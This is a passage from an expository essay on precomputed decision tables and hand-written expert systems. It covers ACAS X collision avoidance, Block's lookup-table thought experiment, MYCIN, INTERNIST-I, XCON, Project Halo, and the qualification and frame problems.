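The developers then model the world as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The VerticalCAS model advances in one-second steps. Each aircraft accelerates at an average rate with probability 0.5, or at one of two extremes with probability 0.25 each, so an advisory has up to nine possible outcomes. The developers also set a reward or penalty for each state and action. They penalize near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet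 horizontally and 100 feet vertically, as well as unnecessary alerts and sudden reversals of advice.

A method called dynamic programming then computes a score for every action in every state. The scores start at zero, and the computer repeatedly applies the update

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the score for action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. The maximum is the score of the best action a′ in that next state, and the sum covers all possible next states. The factor γ gives later rewards less weight. Each round of updates carries the collision penalty back to earlier states, until the scores settle. For VerticalCAS this takes a few minutes.

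Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 5. If giving no advice leaves a 2 percent chance of a near-collision, the expected penalty is 20. If an instruction to climb reduces that chance to 0.2 percent, its expected penalty is 5 + 2 = 7, so climbing scores better. If the two chances were 0.2 and 0.02 percent, the expected penalty would be 2 for giving no advice and 5.2 for climbing, so the system would give no alert.

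The result is a table of nine scores for each VerticalCAS state, or about 328 million numbers. In flight, the aircraft's exact situation usually falls between grid points. VerticalCAS then uses the scores at the nearest point, while ACAS X for airliners takes a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding points. For example, if the grid has points at 100 and 150 feet and the other aircraft is 120 feet higher, the scores at 100 feet get 60 percent of the weight and those at 150 feet get 40 percent. ACAS X also adjusts the scores during the flight for factors outside the table, such as the ground. The long calculation is therefore finished before take-off, but some inference remains at run time.

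Holland and colleagues compared ACAS X, which uses this approach, with TCAS in millions of simulated encounters. TCAS cut the risk of a near-collision to 3.60 percent of the risk with no system, and ACAS X cut it to 1.48 percent, which is 59 percent lower than with TCAS. ACAS X also issued 28 percent fewer of the most disruptive advisories in replays of real encounters. Reaching these results took nine rounds of adjustment over fifteen months. The first three versions alerted less often overall than TCAS but told pilots to climb or descend more often, until the team changed the costs. People had to keep correcting the problem they gave the computer, even though it found the best answers to each version.

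### The size of the table

The score table in the airliner version has two parts, one with 698,819 grid points and the other with about 38 million. The system looks them up in succession, so together they cover 648,591,384,375 combinations. A single table with an entry for every combination would be more than 16,000 times as large. The developers could split the table because the domain has a useful structure, as Schoppers and Chapman would have expected.

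ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives turning advice and needs a larger table. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) reports that the original table took hundreds of gigabytes. Developers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores changed smoothly. The reduced table still took over 2 gigabytes and held scores for five actions in each of 120 million states. Julian and colleagues then trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. Its 600,000 parameters take 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the reduced table's size.

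The network chose a different best action from the table in about 2 percent of the states. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it had a near-collision about 18 percent less often than the table and alerted slightly less often. Julian and colleagues suggest that the network smoothed out errors introduced by the grid. However, the simulations concentrated on near misses. The network also took about 100 times as long as a table lookup, though still under a millisecond, and it made the system harder to certify because nobody can inspect its answers one at a time.

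VerticalCAS shows an even larger reduction, from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes, but the networks cover only part of the original table. Julian and Kochenderfer considered only cases where the other aircraft flies level, so their networks leave out its vertical speed. This removes 38 of every 39 states. The networks are still far smaller than the matching part of the table, and they give the same advice in 94.9 percent of cases.

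Even with these savings, the table grows exponentially with the number of variables. Adding a second nearby aircraft to VerticalCAS would mean adding its altitude, vertical speed and time to horizontal conflict, which would multiply the 36 million states by about 104,000. ACAS X avoids this by storing scores only for encounters with one aircraft and combining them in flight when there are several.

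### Checking every entry

A computer can also check every entry in a table. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues did this for a development version of the airliner table in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They used formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets its specification. For each advisory, they worked out a "safe region", the positions and speeds for which a pilot who follows that advisory will avoid a near-collision. They used theorem-proving software to prove that the regions were correct, then tested the table's advice against them at all 648,591,384,375 grid points.

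Assuming that the pilot takes three seconds to react, 97.7 percent of the points were "safe or unresolvable". A point is unresolvable if no available advisory could be proved safe, for example because the two aircraft are already too close to avoid each other. The published total doesn't separate these points from the safe ones, so fewer than 97.7 percent may have been safe. At the other 2.3 percent, about 15 billion points, the table's advice failed the test although a better advisory was available.

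In one of these counterexamples, the pilot's aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They would have passed through each other's altitude well before they met. The table advised the pilot not to climb, which put the two on course for a near-collision about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced the mistake largely to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving it. In another case, a pilot who reacted slowly to the same advice could climb faster during the three-second delay and then level off into the other aircraft's path.

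The other two counterexamples are cases where the table gave no advice. In one, the second aircraft was 150 feet away horizontally, 1,000 feet higher, and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. If the pilot began to climb during the next second, even an instruction to descend would come too late. In the other, the aircraft were closing so fast that they would meet in about seven seconds.

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are probably false alarms. The proof assumes that a pilot follows an advisory indefinitely, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice every second. The proof also leaves out the adjustments the system makes in flight. But it assumes perfect sensors and aircraft that do not turn, so a point that passes the test may still be dangerous in a real encounter.

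The check also covers only the grid points, and interpolation can produce advice between them that appears at none of them. Suppose "climb" scores 10, "descend" 0 and "level off" 8 at one point, and 0, 10 and 8 at the next. Halfway between, "climb" and "descend" both score 5 and "level off" still scores 8, so the system advises the pilot to level off, which a check of the table could miss.

### Solved games

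Board games are the domain best suited to pre-computation. Their rules are short and exact, and both players can see the whole position. The rules also define who has won, so no one has to judge how bad an outcome is, as they would with an unnecessary alert.

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. They proved that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Their database held the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. They then searched forward from the start until enough lines of play reached the database to complete the proof. A program with these results can avoid losing any game that begins from the normal starting position. But the researchers did not store an answer for every position, so even solved checkers is not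 a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense.

Chess endgame tables do cover every position, up to a limit on the number of pieces. To make one, a program starts from all the checkmates and works backwards, marking the positions from which a player can force a checkmate in one move, then two, and so on. Complete tables now exist for all of the roughly 424 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The most widely used set takes up about 17 terabytes, or roughly a third of a bit per position, so endgames evidently have a good deal of structure to exploit, even if Ginsberg's fear about chess in general is right. But the tables for up to six pieces take only about 150 gigabytes, so the seventh piece made the set over a hundred times larger, and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces.

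### A conversation from a lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined the most ambitious table of all in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His machine holds a typed conversation of limited length, say an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into that time. When a person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It continues like this, always following a conversation that matches everything both sides have typed so far. (Philosophers later nicknamed the machine "Blockhead", but it has no connection with Chapman's program.)

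The machine would pass any one-hour test of typed conversation, yet Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. Any intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers who wrote them. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, as well as on its capacity to give sensible ones. It is hard to name anything the machine does that a very long phone book does not, which counts against the reply that the machine as a whole is intelligent despite its simple workings.

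Block's conclusion is only a limited objection to building competence one domain at a time, because general competence, judged by performance, does not require intelligence in his sense. A pilot needs good advice from ACAS X, and her safety does not depend on whether it understands anything about flying. But general competence does require good performance in situations that nobody prepared for, and Block's machine cannot answer a remark that its programmers left out.

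Nobody could build the machine. Suppose the person has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, and the conversation lasts 30 turns. The programmers would then need replies for 1,000^30, or 10^90, different conversations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Block did not claim that anyone could build it. He was arguing about what the word "intelligence" means, so he needed only a machine that was possible in principle. His argument leaves open how much of a conversation anyone could store in practice, or how far a clever program could compress the list. A program that compressed the list enough to fit on a computer would have to construct most of its replies during the conversation, and Block's comparison with a toaster would no longer obviously apply.

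## How well did hand-written expert systems perform?

The people who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s wrote rules that the program used to work out each answer at run time, whereas Block's programmers had to list every reply in advance. Records survive of how well some of these systems did, including MYCIN, which advised on severe infections, and INTERNIST-I, which tried to cover all of internal medicine. They also survive for XCON, the only one of the three to go into regular use, which configured orders for a computer manufacturer.

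### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed MYCIN at Stanford University in the early 1970s. It identified the bacteria that might be causing an infection, such as meningitis or a blood infection, and recommended antibiotics. Doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work from incomplete evidence.

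Its knowledge base held about 500 rules, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*, though other counts put it nearer 600. One rule, in simplified textbook form, applies to an organism grown from a patient's blood. If the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and rod-shaped, and the patient has serious burns, there is weak evidence (rated 0.4 in the rule) that the organism is *Pseudomonas*.

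MYCIN used backward chaining. Recommending a drug required a list of likely organisms, so the program collected every rule that could identify an organism. Applying the burns rule required the result of the stain. The program looked for other rules that could establish this result and, if there were none, prompted the doctor for it. The doctor could ask why the result was needed, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply. Once the program had a list of likely organisms, a separate procedure chose drugs to cover them and adjusted the dose to the patient's weight.

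The 0.4 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), with 0 for no evidence either way. When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths x and y, MYCIN combines them as

x + y × (1 − x)

A second rule gives *Pseudomonas* a strength of 0.6 when a Gram-negative rod infects a patient with a weakened immune system. If the burned patient also has a weakened immune system, the two rules together give 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The burn rule closes 40 percent of the gap between 0.6 and certainty, and the order of the rules doesn't change the result.

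MYCIN weakens a conclusion when the evidence is uncertain by multiplying each rule's strength by the certainty of its least certain condition. If the doctor gives the stain result a certainty of 0.8, the two rules contribute 0.48 and 0.32, and the total falls from 0.76 to about 0.65. A later version combined evidence for and against a conclusion with the formula (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|). A rule of strength −0.4 would therefore reduce 0.76 to 0.6, exactly cancelling the burns rule.

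MYCIN's developers chose this scheme because ordinary probability theory seemed to need too many numbers. No expert could estimate the chance of each organism for every possible combination of findings. The alternative was to assume that the findings were independent, which was often unrealistic. But adding up certainty factors makes a similar assumption. Serious burns weaken the immune system, so the two *Pseudomonas* rules partly count the same fact twice. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology* notes that lecturers now sometimes use MYCIN as a warning against improvised systems of probability.

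The program performed almost as well when its developers altered the certainty factors of individual rules. One likely reason is that a doctor treating a dangerous infection prescribes drugs against every plausible organism, so the treatment is the same whether *Pseudomonas* scores 0.76 or 0.65.

### The blinded evaluation

Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN's advice in 1979. A physician who did not know how the program worked chose ten cases of meningitis. The researchers gathered ten prescriptions for each case. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the rest came from five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, two less senior doctors and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged whether each prescription was acceptable, without knowing who or what had produced it. Each prescriber could receive up to 80 favourable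 judgements.

| Source of the prescriptions | Judged acceptable (out of 80) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 62.5% |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 | 57.5% |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 | 42.5% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism. Its lead over the best specialist, two judgements on ten cases, is too small to show that it outperformed physicians, although the review *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship* describes its performance in tests as superior to theirs. The evaluation does show that a few hundred rules could match specialists on the kind of case they covered.

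It also shows that the standard for correct treatment was unsettled. The judges rejected more than a third of the best human specialist's prescriptions and often disagreed with one another. Nobody had a written specification to score against, so a prescriber could lose marks just for belonging to a different school of thought.

Hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care. It ran on a large shared computer that few hospitals could access, and it had no connection to patients' records, so doctors had to type answers to a long series of questions. The same review attributes the lack of use to the time this took, the lack of personal computers, and ethical concerns, including who would be responsible for wrong advice. These obstacles had little to do with the quality of the rules, but they meant that no one found out how well the system would have handled ordinary patients, whose cases no physician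 had selected.

### INTERNIST-I and the whole of internal medicine

INTERNIST-I, built at the University of Pittsburgh, was a far broader project. The computer scientist Harry Pople set out to capture the diagnostic skill of Jack Myers, the university's chairman of internal medicine. By 1982 the team had spent about fifteen person-years on the system and had described more than 500 diseases, which is roughly eleven days of one person's time per disease. By some reports, those diseases covered 70 to 80 percent of the diagnoses in internal medicine.

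Each disease had a profile listing its associated findings, such as symptoms and test results. Each finding in a profile had an evoking strength, from 0 to 5, for how strongly it suggests the disease, and a frequency, from 1 to 5, for how often patients with the disease have it. The two can be very different. For example, most people with influenza are tired, but tiredness hardly suggests influenza. Each finding also had an "import", from 1 to 5, for how important it was to explain the finding, regardless of the disease.

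The program turned these numbers into points. Suppose a disease explains two of a patient's findings, which add 40 and 10 points to its score. Patients with the disease usually have a fever and this one does not, which subtracts 15. The patient also has a minor finding that the disease does not explain, which subtracts 6 and leaves a total of 29. The program then compared the leading disease with its rivals. Two diseases were rivals if together they explained no more findings than one of them did alone. The program asked questions to separate the rivals, settled on one, removed the findings it explained, and started again on the rest.

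Randolph Miller, Pople and Myers tested INTERNIST-I on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic exercises. The program found 25 of the 43 confirmed diagnoses, the doctors at the treating hospital found 28, and the experts the journal invited to discuss the cases found 35. The program did respectably for such hard cases, but its developers concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

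They reported that the program could not reason about anatomy or the order of events. It sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong disease, and because it settled on one diagnosis at a time, it could not weigh explanations that spanned several problems. It also could not explain its reasoning. Most of these faults would have remained even if the team had finished the other 20 to 30 percent of the profiles, because knowing that a blocked duct causes trouble upstream, or that a cause comes before its effect, does not belong to the profile of any one disease.

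A consultation with INTERNIST-I took 30 to 90 minutes, which was too long for most clinics. The program remained a research and teaching tool until Quick Medical Reference, a successor for personal computers, replaced it in the mid-1980s.

### XCON's task and its rules

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers from a long list, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Orders often lacked a cable or a cabinet, or included parts that did not work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams showing assemblers where everything went. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional software.

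John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began a rule-based program for the job in December 1978. He called it R1, and Digital later named it XCON. It took in a customer's order, added or substituted parts where necessary, and produced diagrams of how the parts, typically about 90, fitted together. One rule that McDermott translates into English in *The Formative Years* (1981) has eight conditions. For example, the program must be placing modules in a box of the computer, the next module must be a certain kind of terminal interface that does not yet have panel space, and enough slots of the right type must be free. If all eight conditions hold, XCON starts checking for panel space.

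XCON used forward chaining, applying one rule at a time to a store of facts that held the order and the half-finished configuration. If one matching rule used all the facts that another did and more, XCON chose the more specific rule, on the assumption that someone had written it for that special case. A subtask was finished when none of its rules matched.

McDermott had expected the program to propose arrangements, test them and undo the bad ones, but it never had to. Configuring a system took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step, which makes about 10^477 routes through the task, far too many to store or search. But the parts could always be placed in an order that made each placement final, and the rules were sufficient to determine that order step by step. Blockhead's block-stacking task also had a structure that made a very large space manageable.

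### XCON's accuracy and savings

The first version of XCON had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. By September 1979 it had about 750. McDermott was surprised that the special cases needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. He got most of this knowledge by showing XCON's output to Digital's experts and asking what was wrong. The experts could rarely state a rule until they saw a mistake caused by its absence. For two subtasks, they swore they had told him everything, but they were wrong.

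Digital then tested XCON on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of which concerned details finer than technical editors normally worked out. The developers corrected the program after each batch of ten orders, so the test was also part of the program's development. The experts were very impressed, and Digital put the program to work in January 1980, with a technical editor to check its diagrams.

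Many people expected XCON to get at least 90 percent of orders right soon afterwards. Instead, from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the parts database, orders typed in incorrectly, and reports where nothing was wrong. The first three groups, which were faults in XCON's own rules and data, affected about 24 percent of orders. The validation had found mistakes at about the same rate, 12 in 50 orders, so Digital's staff had little reason to expect much better.

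One complaint was about output that the developers considered correct. They had designed XCON to add any missing parts to an order, and about a fifth of orders were incomplete. The factory preferred to assemble what it could while someone asked the customer about the rest. McDermott and two Digital employees changed the program so that it configured incomplete orders a second time without the added parts. The change took less than a month of one person's work.

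XCON did improve. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives the commonly quoted figures: 80,000 orders by 1986, 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and savings of about $25 million a year. These figures are second-hand, and the accuracy rate depends on how large an error must be to count. But the savings are plausible. If the orders were spread evenly over six years, $25 million a year would be a little under $2,000 per order, for machines that could cost well over $100,000. The savings came from faster assembly and from giving away fewer parts to make up for mistakes. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every computer system Digital sold.

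### The cost of keeping XCON up to date

| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 |
| September 1979 | about 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 |
| December 1980 | about 850 |
| Mid-1980s | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| 1989 | 10,129 |

The number of rules fell in 1980 because McDermott's team rewrote the program in a newer version of its rule language. The team removed about 150 of the original rules because they were redundant or one general rule could replace several. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to make a program disorganized, so that someone later has to clean it up, and he expected further rewrites.

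*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules, roughly four times as many as the program contained when it passed its first test. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from Digital, that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed annually, and calls upkeep the most serious drawback of the rules. Much of the change came from Digital's own products, because staff had to update XCON whenever the company introduced a new disk drive or cabinet.

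XCON also became harder to change. Soloway and colleagues describe its performance as satisfactory but report that changes were increasingly difficult to make. A new rule can interfere with any other rule that matches the same situation. Increasing the number of rules about eightfold, from 750 to 6,200, increases the number of pairs 68-fold, from about 281,000 to about 19 million. Grouping the rules by subtask rules out most of these conflicts, but people have to maintain the groups. Digital eventually developed a new language, RIME, to make the organisation of the rules explicit, and began to rewrite XCON in it.

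Counts of XCON's rules at the end of the 1980s differ. *Modeling Object Oriented Constraint Programs in Z* gives 17,000 rules and 31,000 components for 1989, a figure that may include the related programs Digital had built around XCON by then.

Digital planned a group of 12 people to look after XCON in its first year. Five worked on the rules, three collected data on parts, three dealt with how other departments used the program, and one managed the group. Programmers took about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Stephen Polit of Digital recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

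Digital could afford it. If each of the 12 people had cost $100,000 a year, the group would have cost $1.2 million, about a twentieth of the estimated savings. But when Digital added XSEL, a program that helped salespeople draw up orders for XCON, the existing group had no time to maintain it, and the company had to train more people. Polit describes the training course Digital then set up, which had fourteen weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship. Covering many domains this way would require many such groups, and few domains offer savings of $25 million a year.

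### What the successes had in common

Digital's orders arrived in a form XCON could use, because a fixed list of parts was enough to describe them completely. For the first computer model XCON handled, the list had 420 parts, with eight to ten facts about each. MYCIN also had a fixed vocabulary, of organisms and drugs, and INTERNIST-I had one of diseases and findings, but a doctor first had to describe the patient in those terms.

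The standard of success was also more stable for configuring computers at Digital than for treating patients. Although the parts changed constantly, a finished computer always had to contain everything it needed, and its parts had to fit and work together. Assemblers could usually identify XCON's mistakes, whereas the infectious-disease specialists who judged MYCIN could not agree on what counted as a mistake.

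Experts gave a great deal of time to XCON, MYCIN and INTERNIST-I. Digital's experts kept giving time to XCON after it was in use, because checking configurations was already their job. MYCIN and INTERNIST-I were not in routine use, so their developers never received the steady supply of corrections that XCON's did.

Luck also played a part. McDermott's team nearly began with the PDP-11, an older Digital product line with more than ten times as many parts and vaguer rules about how they fitted together. McDermott thought that if they had, Digital would probably never have adopted XCON. The two tasks were essentially identical in the abstract, so developers cannot tell from the kind of task alone whether a few hundred rules will be enough to start with.

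The programs still could not detect when a case fell outside their knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observe in *Expert Systems* that systems like MYCIN focus sharply on a single task, but that their rules often do not specify the limits of what they cover. At Digital, the technical editor who checked the diagrams could catch an order that XCON was not equipped to handle. A doctor using MYCIN would have had to recognise a patient outside its scope without the program's help.

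## Where does hand-written domain knowledge fail?

Some of the faults in expert systems arose because writing knowledge down took so much work. Reducing that work would fix these faults, and language models may now reduce it. Other faults were failures of principle that would have remained even if writing had taken no work, because nobody could have said what to write or when the list was complete. Both kinds look like missing rules, so telling them apart takes some care.

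### Getting knowledge out of experts

To build an expert system, a developer usually interviews experts and turns their answers into rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, called the people who do this work knowledge engineers and listed acquiring the knowledge among their main technical problems. Researchers came to call this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, pointed out that the usual method assumes that the knowledge exists and that an available expert can put it into words. Sometimes neither assumption holds, and *Learning Linear Causal Models* notes that many tasks have no human expert to interview.

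The philosopher Michael Polanyi had already given a reason to doubt that experts can put their knowledge into words. He called knowledge that people use but cannot state "tacit", and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. To stay upright, a cyclist steers into each wobble along a curve that depends on the angle of lean and the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride. But Polanyi could write it down, and an engineer could build it into a machine. So knowledge that an expert cannot state can sometimes still be written down, either because someone else discovers it by studying what the expert does or because, as with XCON, experts can state a rule once they see a mistake.

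Project Halo showed how expensive it can be to encode knowledge by hand. In 2002 its sponsor, Vulcan, paid three teams to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook in four months, so that programs could answer questions from the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American school pupils take for university credit. Three chemistry professors marked the programs' answers to 100 new questions. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) reports that the programs got between 30 and 50 percent right. The organisers equated a score above 40 percent with a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, close to the human average of 2.82. They also estimated that encoding had cost each team about $10,000 a page, which would come to $10 million for a 1,000-page textbook.

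UT Austin's *Project Halo*, a page by a research group from one of the teams, describes the pilot as proof that developers can build such systems quickly and that the systems do very well on hard new questions. This is too generous, because the programs never processed the questions as written. Specialists in formal logic had two weeks to translate the exam by hand.

In the next phase, scientists entered the knowledge themselves, using a system called AURA. For example, a biologist draws a diagram with a line labelled "has part" connecting a eukaryotic cell to its nucleus, and AURA turns the diagram into logical rules. Other people then rewrite exam questions in simplified English. A question about how far a car travels while it speeds up from 12 to 25 metres per second in 6 seconds becomes five short sentences, starting with "A car is driving." AURA finds the right equations and calculates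 the answer, 111 metres.

Using knowledge written by its most experienced biology author, AURA scored more than 70 percent on practice questions available during the writing, but only 47 percent on the full set of new questions. In chemistry the score fell from 73 percent to 18 percent. Gunning and colleagues blame this partly on the chemist, who had fitted the knowledge too closely to the practice questions, and partly on AURA, which gave authors no way to enter step-by-step procedures.

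The biologist spent about 600 hours on 44 pages, or nearly 14 hours a page. If a biologist costs $100 an hour, that is about $1,400 a page, a seventh of the pilot's rate, excluding the cost of developing AURA. Those pages covered 23 percent of the biology syllabus, so at that pace the whole syllabus would take about 2,600 hours. Three biologists working for an organisation in India later wrote their own version of the same material, and it scored 75 percent on the new questions.

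Much of the acquisition problem is therefore the time it takes to write the knowledge down, but extra hours improved scores less and less. On a subset of new questions chosen to suit AURA, the version an experienced author wrote in 120 hours scored 60 percent, while the version that took 600 hours scored 76 percent. No individual author's version scored above 80 percent, even on the practice questions. AURA's designers had expected its main kinds of knowledge, such as concepts, equations and tables, to be enough for only about half of AP questions. Authors could not add the knowledge needed for the rest by working longer with the same tools, though better tools might let them.

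### Rules with endless exceptions

Nobody can finish listing the conditions an action needs to succeed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem and illustrated it with the everyday rule that a person with a rowboat can cross a river. The boat must have oars and rowlocks to hold them in place, the oars and rowlocks must be unbroken and fit each other, and the boat must not leak. Anyone can add more conditions. The boat must not be chained to a tree, the river must not be frozen or in flood, and the person must know how to row.

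Each of these conditions is reasonable, but together they make the rule nearly useless, because a program would have to establish all of them before concluding that the boat will work. Even then, a critic could think of another. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy imagines a tiresome puzzle-solver who objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

Textbook science has the same problem on a smaller scale. One question in the Halo pilot asked for the acidity of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and for an explanation if the answer looked unreasonable. Students learn to estimate the concentration of hydrogen ions as the square root of the acid's strength times its concentration. Here that gives

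√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

which is a pH of about 7.4. But a pH above 7 is alkaline, and adding an acid to water cannot make it alkaline. The usual method ignores the ions that water itself produces, which is fine until the acid is this weak and this dilute. Including them gives a pH of about 6.97. All three Halo systems failed badly on this question. Their authors could have added the missing condition in a few minutes, if they had thought of it.

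McCarthy's repair, circumscription, keeps the rule short. The rule becomes "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it", and the program assumes that nothing prevents the crossing except what follows from the facts it has. In logical notation, let P(x) mean "x prevents the crossing", and let A(P) be everything the program has been told about P. Circumscription then adds the following for any property Φ:

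[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Suppose the facts would still be true with Φ in place of P, and everything with property Φ also has property P. Then only things with property Φ have property P. In the crossing example, P is the property of preventing the crossing. If the program has no information about obstacles, Φ can be a property that nothing has, so the program concludes that nothing prevents the crossing. If someone then mentions a leak that prevents it, Φ has to apply to the leak, and the program withdraws its conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow a conclusion to be withdrawn this way, because a new fact never invalidates a proof. Logicians call reasoning that does allow it "non-monotonic".

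Circumscription lets developers add exceptions one at a time without rewriting the rule, but they still have to supply each exception. A program with no rule about leaks will plan a crossing in a leaking boat, even if the leak is among the facts it was given. Circumscription can also be too optimistic. If the program is given only the fact that a leak or a problem with the oars will prevent the crossing, it concludes that just one of them will, though both might.

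McCarthy recognised that the conclusion is correct only if the facts include everything relevant. This is a safe assumption in a puzzle, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or implies, but at a real river it is only a guess. Digital's computer orders were much more like a puzzle because they drew on a fixed parts list. For the river, the list of relevant facts could never be completed, however easy it became to write them down, so the qualification problem is a failure in principle there. A shorter list can still be good enough, because most crossings don't meet an obstacle that it leaves out.

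### What an action leaves unchanged

Developers also have to state what an action does not change. In the puzzle that McCarthy discusses in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, six people have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. The puzzle's wording does not include the fact that rowing changes neither the number of people nor the size of the boat. A human solver takes this for granted, but a program that reasons by logical proof can use only facts that it can look up or prove. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969.

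Writing down all the knowledge a domain requires is laborious. Suppose a domain has 100 actions and 200 facts that can change, and each action changes three of them. Developers need 300 statements about what changes and 19,700 about what stays the same. Adding another such action would require 197 more statements about what stays the same.

Many programs avoid this with a convention. STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, gave each action a list of facts to add and a list to delete, and left every other fact unchanged. The convention works only if the lists are complete. If the lists for rowing update the boat's position but not the passengers', the program will still have the passengers on the first bank after the boat crosses.

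McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, tried a more general repair. He treated any change as an abnormality and had the program assume as few abnormalities as possible. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote XCON) found a simple story for which this approach fails. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man. In the obvious outcome, the man's death is the only abnormality after the gun is loaded. But there is also only one if the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives, so minimising abnormalities gives no reason to prefer the obvious outcome.

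Raymond Reiter published a better method in 1991. It organises the knowledge by fact rather than by action:

A fact is true after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it was true before and the action does not make it false.

The domain with 200 facts now needs 200 of these statements, each listing the actions that affect one fact, and nobody has to write the other 19,700. Reiter's title calls the method "a simple solution (sometimes)". The method depends on a complete list of the ways each fact can change. People can often write that list for a bounded domain, where the frame problem then becomes mostly a matter of notation. They usually can't write it for ordinary life, for the same reason that they can't list everything that might stop a rowboat.

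### Cases just outside the domain

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, calls expert systems brittle partly because they are hard to extend beyond their planned scope and partly because they usually don't detect their own limits. His example is MYCIN, a medical expert system. If a doctor reports cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but cholera also causes severe diarrhoea that needs its own treatment, and without that treatment the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

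MYCIN detected some cases outside its domain. If a doctor entered a bacterium not in its vocabulary, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it printed "unrecognized response". Cholera was more dangerous because MYCIN recognized the word "cholera" but had no concept of death, so it detected nothing unusual in the consultation.

The experts McCarthy consulted disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought doctors could safely use MYCIN if someone kept it up to date with new tests, diseases and drugs. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it gave no warning when a case was beyond its knowledge. McCarthy thought it did reasonably well if the user had common sense and understood its limits. A doctor would presumably see that the diarrhoea needed treating and look elsewhere for a treatment.

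*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes an approach in which a program detects that a case is beyond its competence and asks for help. In a mature system, this would occasionally prompt someone to check the output, while in a growing one it would prompt someone to add new rules.

One simple way to do this is to store the range of values in past cases and flag anything outside it. A system for blood tests that has only handled adults can then flag a three-year-old. But the check may raise too many alarms. Suppose each case has 30 independent measurements, and each has a 1 percent chance of falling outside its range in a routine case. Then 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent, of routine cases would trigger a warning, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Developers can widen the ranges to reduce false alarms, but the system will then miss more of the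 cases that matter.

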